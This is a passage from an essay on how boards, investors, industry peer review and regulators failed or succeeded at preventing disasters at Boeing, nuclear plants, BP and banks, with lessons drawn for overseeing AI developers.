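The shareholders accused Boeing's directors of breaching their oversight duty. This duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. William Allen, who then headed the Delaware Court of Chancery, wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that they learn of serious problems. They breach the duty if they never try to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore what they learn from it. They must know that they are failing to do their job, so carelessness is not enough. Allen called this possibly the hardest claim to win in corporate law.

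Such claims became somewhat easier to bring after the Delaware Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*, a 2015 outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, killed three people and forced the company to recall all its products and lay off more than a third of its staff. Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss food safety. Managers did not have to report to the board on the subject, and the warnings they received never reached the directors. The justices let the lawsuit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" to an ice cream company. Blue Bell's compliance with some food regulations did not show that its directors were supervising safety.

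Zurn found much the same failings at Boeing. The board first met almost four weeks after the 2018 crash, on an optional call. In February 2019 it decided to delay its investigation until regulators had finished theirs, and the second plane crashed 13 days later. One director then recalled in an email that he and a colleague had served on another company's board that started every meeting with safety, before finances. Zurn took this as evidence that the directors knew what Boeing's board was missing.

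She let the claim against the directors go ahead. In *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, they replied that she had ruled on a partial record and said they were confident about what the full record would show. The two sides settled in November 2021, before either account was tested at trial. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the company agreed to keep a board committee on safety, appoint directors with relevant expertise and separate the jobs of chair and chief executive.

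The money went to Boeing, which benefited its shareholders rather than the families of the dead. Zurn called the passengers and their families the primary victims, but said corporate law also recognises the company and its shareholders as victims because the crashes cost them billions. The oversight duty requires directors to protect the company from that kind of loss. If nobody could trace an AI-assisted attack to the model's developer, the developer's shareholders might have no loss to sue over.

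The duty also takes effect mainly after the harm is done, and little of the loss is recovered. By 2020 Boeing estimated the cost of the crashes at more than $22 billion, so the settlement recovered about 1% of it. The new committee may have helped future passengers more than the payment did, because it made particular directors responsible for asking about safety.

### What the safety committee could not prevent

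In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. The pilots landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair some rivets, failed to put the bolts back and made no record of removing them.

By this time Boeing's board was discussing safety at every meeting, according to *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026). Its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Directors heard about inexperienced workers, defective parts from suppliers, debris left inside planes and work done out of order. Shareholders sued again, arguing that these reports were warnings the board had ignored.

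Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. She distinguished legal risks from business risks. Directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, but how fast to build planes with a new workforce is a business decision, which courts presume directors make in good faith. Boeing's managers had reported the problems along with their plans to fix them, which suggested the reporting system was working. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, partners at the law firm that represented Boeing's directors, point out that the dismissal was with prejudice, so these shareholders cannot bring the same claims again.

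The two rulings give directors a strong reason to ask about safety and a much weaker one to act on the answers. An AI developer's directors would risk being held liable if they had never asked for a safety report. But if they heard that a model was risky, discussed the engineers' concerns and approved the release because they thought the risk was manageable, they would probably be protected unless the release broke a law. The content of AI laws therefore matters even in lawsuits between shareholders and directors.

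The FAA acted much faster than the courts after the panel blew off. It grounded 171 planes within hours, and within three weeks it had stopped Boeing from building more than 38 MAXs a month. It later found 97 apparent breaches of its rules, and said the limit would stay until it was satisfied with Boeing's quality control. A production limit reduces the company's sales every month, so managers have an immediate reason to fix the problem. The FAA's failure in 2018 shows that a regulator with this power may still use it too late.

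### Three Mile Island and peer review

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the reactor core melted, but little radiation escaped.

People in the industry already knew about this danger. The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no serious damage. More than a year before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which made both reactors, warned colleagues that the result could be much worse at full power. A letter to customers might have prevented the accident, but the Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate it, found that the company did not pass clear instructions on to the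 plants.

Investors had seen no comparable disaster before the accident. *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011), a presentation by a former nuclear executive, notes that American reactors had run for a combined 400 years without a major event. After the accident, companies cancelled about 100 planned plants, and regulators issued no new licences for 32 years. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed, but owners of nuclear plants could see that one company's mistake might cost them all a lot of money.

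The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. According to the National Academies, a committee chaired by an executive of the utility Commonwealth Edison had proposed it. INPO evaluates each American plant every two years. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes how a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends two weeks watching how the plant runs. The team then reports the problems it found, and the plant's managers have to say how they will fix them.

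The reports are confidential, but INPO briefs the company's chief executive, and all the chief executives attend a yearly conference. Michael Morris, then chairman of a company that owned a nuclear plant, told Claims Journal (2010) that their involvement was the key to INPO's success. If a chief executive does not respond, INPO can go to the company's board. Wallace says INPO's pressure can lead to a plant's shutdown or changes of leadership. INPO had less authority at first, and some members resisted it during its first five years, until senior executives reviewed it and made it stronger.

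INPO's rating also affects what a plant pays for insurance and how much cover it can get. The blogger Jack Devanney, a critic of the official US nuclear regulator, thinks it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant that did not belong to INPO.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the official regulator, can shut a plant down, and INPO has depended on that power. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the board of the company that owned the plant that the company's managers were to blame, and its top executives left.

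Wallace credits INPO and self-regulation with large improvements. In the 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2011 it produced 91% and normally had no such shutdowns. He is an insider, and the NRC's stricter rules and the companies' growing experience must also have helped. Following INPO's advice was also profitable, because a plant running at 91% sells 44% more electricity than one running at 63%. An AI developer that delays a model for safety cannot count on earning more as a result.

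INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin lining to contain the pressure. More than twenty years of INPO peer reviews had not prevented it. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection, and its inspector general concluded that concern about the company's costs had influenced the decision.

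### Liability for nuclear accidents

American nuclear companies have a financial reason to supervise one another. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each plant. If an accident does more damage than that, the operators of all reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

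The Act's cap protects shareholders from the cost of the worst accidents, which weakens their reason to prevent them. But the shared-payment arrangement, which Devanney calls a "suicide pact", gives every operator a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country.

Japanese law sets no limit on what a nuclear operator owes for damage from an accident, but that liability did not make the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) careful enough. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike the Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose defences assumed a wave of about 6 metres. TEPCO's executives asked for more research and did not build a higher wall. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

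An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made and that TEPCO and the regulators could and should have foreseen it. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The nuclear safety agency, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, let TEPCO put off improvements.

TEPCO could not pay for the damage, which the government estimated in 2016 at more than ¥21 trillion, or about $190 billion. The state took control of the company in 2012. TEPCO's liability was unlimited, but it could pay only what it had, so most of the possible harm still fell on others. The American cap would have covered less than a tenth of the estimated damage.

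Three months after the meltdowns, TEPCO's shareholders voted down a proposal to give up nuclear power. Some shareholders later sued former executives on the company's behalf, and in 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of the executives to pay TEPCO about ¥13 trillion. An appeal court reversed the decision in 2025 because it did not think the forecasts gave the executives enough reason to expect such a tsunami. The commission and the appeal court disagreed about what executives should do with an alarming but uncertain estimate. The directors of an AI company may face the same question before every major release.

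In 2012, Japan moved control over nuclear safety from the ministry that promoted nuclear power to a new, more independent regulator. The owners of its reactors also set up a peer review body modelled on INPO.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, killing 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had hired from Transocean. The government estimated that nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped before BP closed the well 87 days later.

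Every worker on the rig had the authority to stop work he thought was unsafe. BP's engineers on shore could have ordered more tests. BP's board had a committee on safety, ethics and the environment, which Boeing's board lacked at the time. The company had also promised to improve after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005.

The commission that President Obama appointed to investigate concluded in *Deep Water* (2011) that the main cause was a failure of management at BP, Transocean and the contractor Halliburton. BP had no adequate system for judging the risks of late changes to the well. It used only six of the devices that keep the pipe centred while cement sets around it, although more were needed according to Halliburton's computer model. It sent home a team that could have tested the cement. The crew and BP's supervisors then misread a pressure test that showed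 the well was not sealed. The commission could not say whether the companies made these and other risky decisions to save money, but many of the decisions clearly saved time.

After the accident, BP's share price fell by more than half in two months and the company suspended its dividend. By 2018 BP put the total cost at about $65 billion. An American law of 1990 capped a company's liability for economic damage at $75 million, but the cap did not cover the clean-up or cases of gross negligence, and BP waived it. BP's shareholders therefore paid for much of the harm to outsiders, as the case for shareholder control requires.

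That prospect gave BP a strong financial reason to avoid the accident, but it did not prevent it. A day of drilling cost about $1 million. If BP expected a blowout to cost $65 billion, saving a day made financial sense only if it raised the chance of a blowout by less than one in 65,000. Nobody on the rig could have estimated the risk so precisely, and the people there did not seem to think a blowout was likely. They could see, however, that the well was about six weeks late. The threat of a huge loss does little to change a decision if the person making it does not recognise the danger.

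Past success may have made the danger harder to recognise. The Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without an accident serious enough to keep a worker off the job, and executives from BP and Transocean were visiting on the day of the blowout, partly to praise that record. Such a record mostly reflects falls and hand injuries, which are much more common than blowouts, so a crew can be very good at preventing injuries and still be badly prepared for a disaster.

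The federal agency that supervised offshore drilling could refuse a permit, but it also collected royalties from the oil companies. The commission found that the agency lacked the money and engineering expertise to do its job, and the agency's rules did not require the pressure test that the crew misread. After the accident, the government suspended deepwater drilling for several months, assigned safety regulation and royalty collection to separate agencies, and required companies to have safety management systems.

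The commission also wanted the oil industry to create its own version of INPO. It warned that oil companies compete and guard their technology, whereas the nuclear utilities of 1979 did not compete for the same customers. It wanted the new body to be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobbying group. Instead, the institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation in 2011.

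### Banks that listened to their shareholders

In banking, shareholders sometimes approved decisions that led to disaster. In August 2007, after trouble in the American mortgage market had begun to spread, shareholders of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) approved the purchase of much of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, with 94.5% of votes in favour. The directors had backed it unanimously. Just over a year later RBS was close to collapse, and the British government eventually put £45.5 billion into it. The directors had approved the deal after very little investigation of what they were buying, according to a 2011 report by the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA), and the shareholders had known even less than the directors.

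In *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz tested more widely whether banks with better shareholder representation coped better with the crisis. They compared share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 at banks in many countries, each with more than $50 billion of assets. They measured how shareholder-friendly each board was with a commercial rating of practices that investors recommend, such as having more independent directors. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis, and they had not been less risky beforehand.

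Share prices before the crisis were also a poor guide to which banks were well run. The quarter of banks that did worst in the crisis lost about 87% of their value, but had returned about 33% in 2006. The quarter that did best lost about 17%, and had returned only about 8% in 2006.

The study does not prove that shareholder-friendly boards caused the losses, because banks with such boards may have differed in other ways. It also measured only what happened to investors, not to people who lost their jobs or homes. But its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that banks failed because directors neglected their shareholders. In another study, Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks did no better if their chief executives' interests were closely tied to those of shareholders, and by some measures did worse. The chief executives generally did not sell their shares before the crash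 and lost huge sums, so most evidently thought the risks were worth taking.

John Armour and Jeffrey Gordon argue in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014) that directors of systemically important firms, whose failure would damage the whole financial system, should not be guided by the share price. The share price leaves out most of the damage the firm's failure would do to others. It is also a poor guide for diversified shareholders, who would bear part of that damage through their other holdings.

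Armour and Gordon therefore wanted to weaken the business judgment rule for such firms, so that directors and senior managers could be liable for taking careless risks with the financial system. Delaware courts have not weakened the rule in this way. Citigroup's shareholders sued its directors over its losses on risky mortgages, and in 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of the case because it considered the directors' failure a misjudgment of business risk. Zurn relied on that ruling when she dismissed the second Boeing lawsuit.

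The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that the 2008 crisis was avoidable, and that regulators had failed to use many of the powers they already had. Governments have since made large banks hold more capital, so shareholders lose more before anyone else does. Since 2016 bankers in Britain have needed regulators' approval to take senior posts, and regulators can fine or ban them for failing to supervise their part of the business. Regulators also make banks hold back part of senior bankers' bonuses for several years and recover money if problems emerge later.

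In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the US Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its governance. The bank agreed to replace four directors that year, and the limit lasted until 2025. However, supervisors failed to act forcefully at Silicon Valley Bank. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, they had identified many of the bank's weaknesses before it collapsed in 2023.

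### What an AI regulator could borrow

The following table compares the four industries:

| Industry | Who inside could have stopped the danger | What investors saw or did beforehand | Outside authority | Main changes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation (737 MAX) | Board, which had no safety committee | Record orders, revenue and share price | FAA, which grounded the planes after the second crash | Board safety committee; production limit after the 2024 accident |
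| Nuclear power (Three Mile Island and Fukushima) | Reactor maker and plant managers; TEPCO's executives | In the US, 400 reactor-years without a major event | NRC; in Japan, an agency within the ministry promoting nuclear power | INPO and stricter rules; a new Japanese regulator |
| Oil (Deepwater Horizon) | Any worker on the rig; BP's engineers and board | Seven years without a serious injury on the rig | Agency that also collected royalties | Separate safety agency; compulsory safety management systems |
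| Banking (2008) | Boards and senior managers | 94.5% vote for the RBS deal; high returns at banks that later did worst | Supervisors who left many powers unused | More capital; control over senior managers and bonuses |

In all four industries, someone had information about the danger before the disaster, but investors did not make the company act on it. A board safety committee is not enough to solve this problem, since BP had one in 2010 and Boeing in 2024.

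Regulators would find it harder to measure the danger from AI. The FAA could predict a crash every two to three years because it knew how many MAXs were flying and how the faulty sensor affected them. Nuclear companies can count emergency shutdowns. Nobody knows how often a new model will help someone attack a water plant, and a single success could be catastrophic. Near misses are easier to count. The ignored warning from Davis-Besse is a good argument for making developers share them, because one company's near miss may be the best evidence of the danger at another.

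INPO's reviewers also know what a well-run reactor looks like. Most American plants use one of two basic designs and may run for decades, so a visit every two years is often enough. An AI developer can release several generations of models in that time, and developers have not agreed on how safe a model must be. A rival's engineers would learn valuable secrets by inspecting a developer's models. Independent experts could inspect them instead, but they would need access to the models and enough computing power to test them.

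The nuclear industry's insurance arrangement might be easier to copy. Suppose a law made each of five leading developers pay up to $20 billion towards a disaster caused by any of them. Each would have a reason to check whether the other four were being careful. Without such a law, a developer might gain customers from a rival's accident. But together they would pay at most $100 billion, which is only 1% of a $10 trillion disaster. The five companies might also find it easier to agree on lenient inspections than to criticise one another.

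A nuclear reactor stays on a licensed site, and the NRC knows where it is. If an AI model runs only on its developer's computers, a regulator could make the developer withdraw it about as quickly as the FAA grounded the 171 planes. But if the developer has published the model for anyone to download, an order to the company won't recover the copies people already have. Approval before release therefore matters more for downloadable models than for those a company can switch off.

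The regulator would also need to understand what it was approving. The NRC keeps inspectors at every American nuclear plant, where they can watch the work and talk to the staff. An inspector based at an AI company could see test results before a launch without waiting for managers to report them. But the FAA had decades of experience with aircraft and still removed all mention of MCAS from its 2017 report on pilot training, because Boeing had not explained how dangerous the software was. An AI inspector would therefore need the power to run her own tests and to delay the launch until she had finished them.
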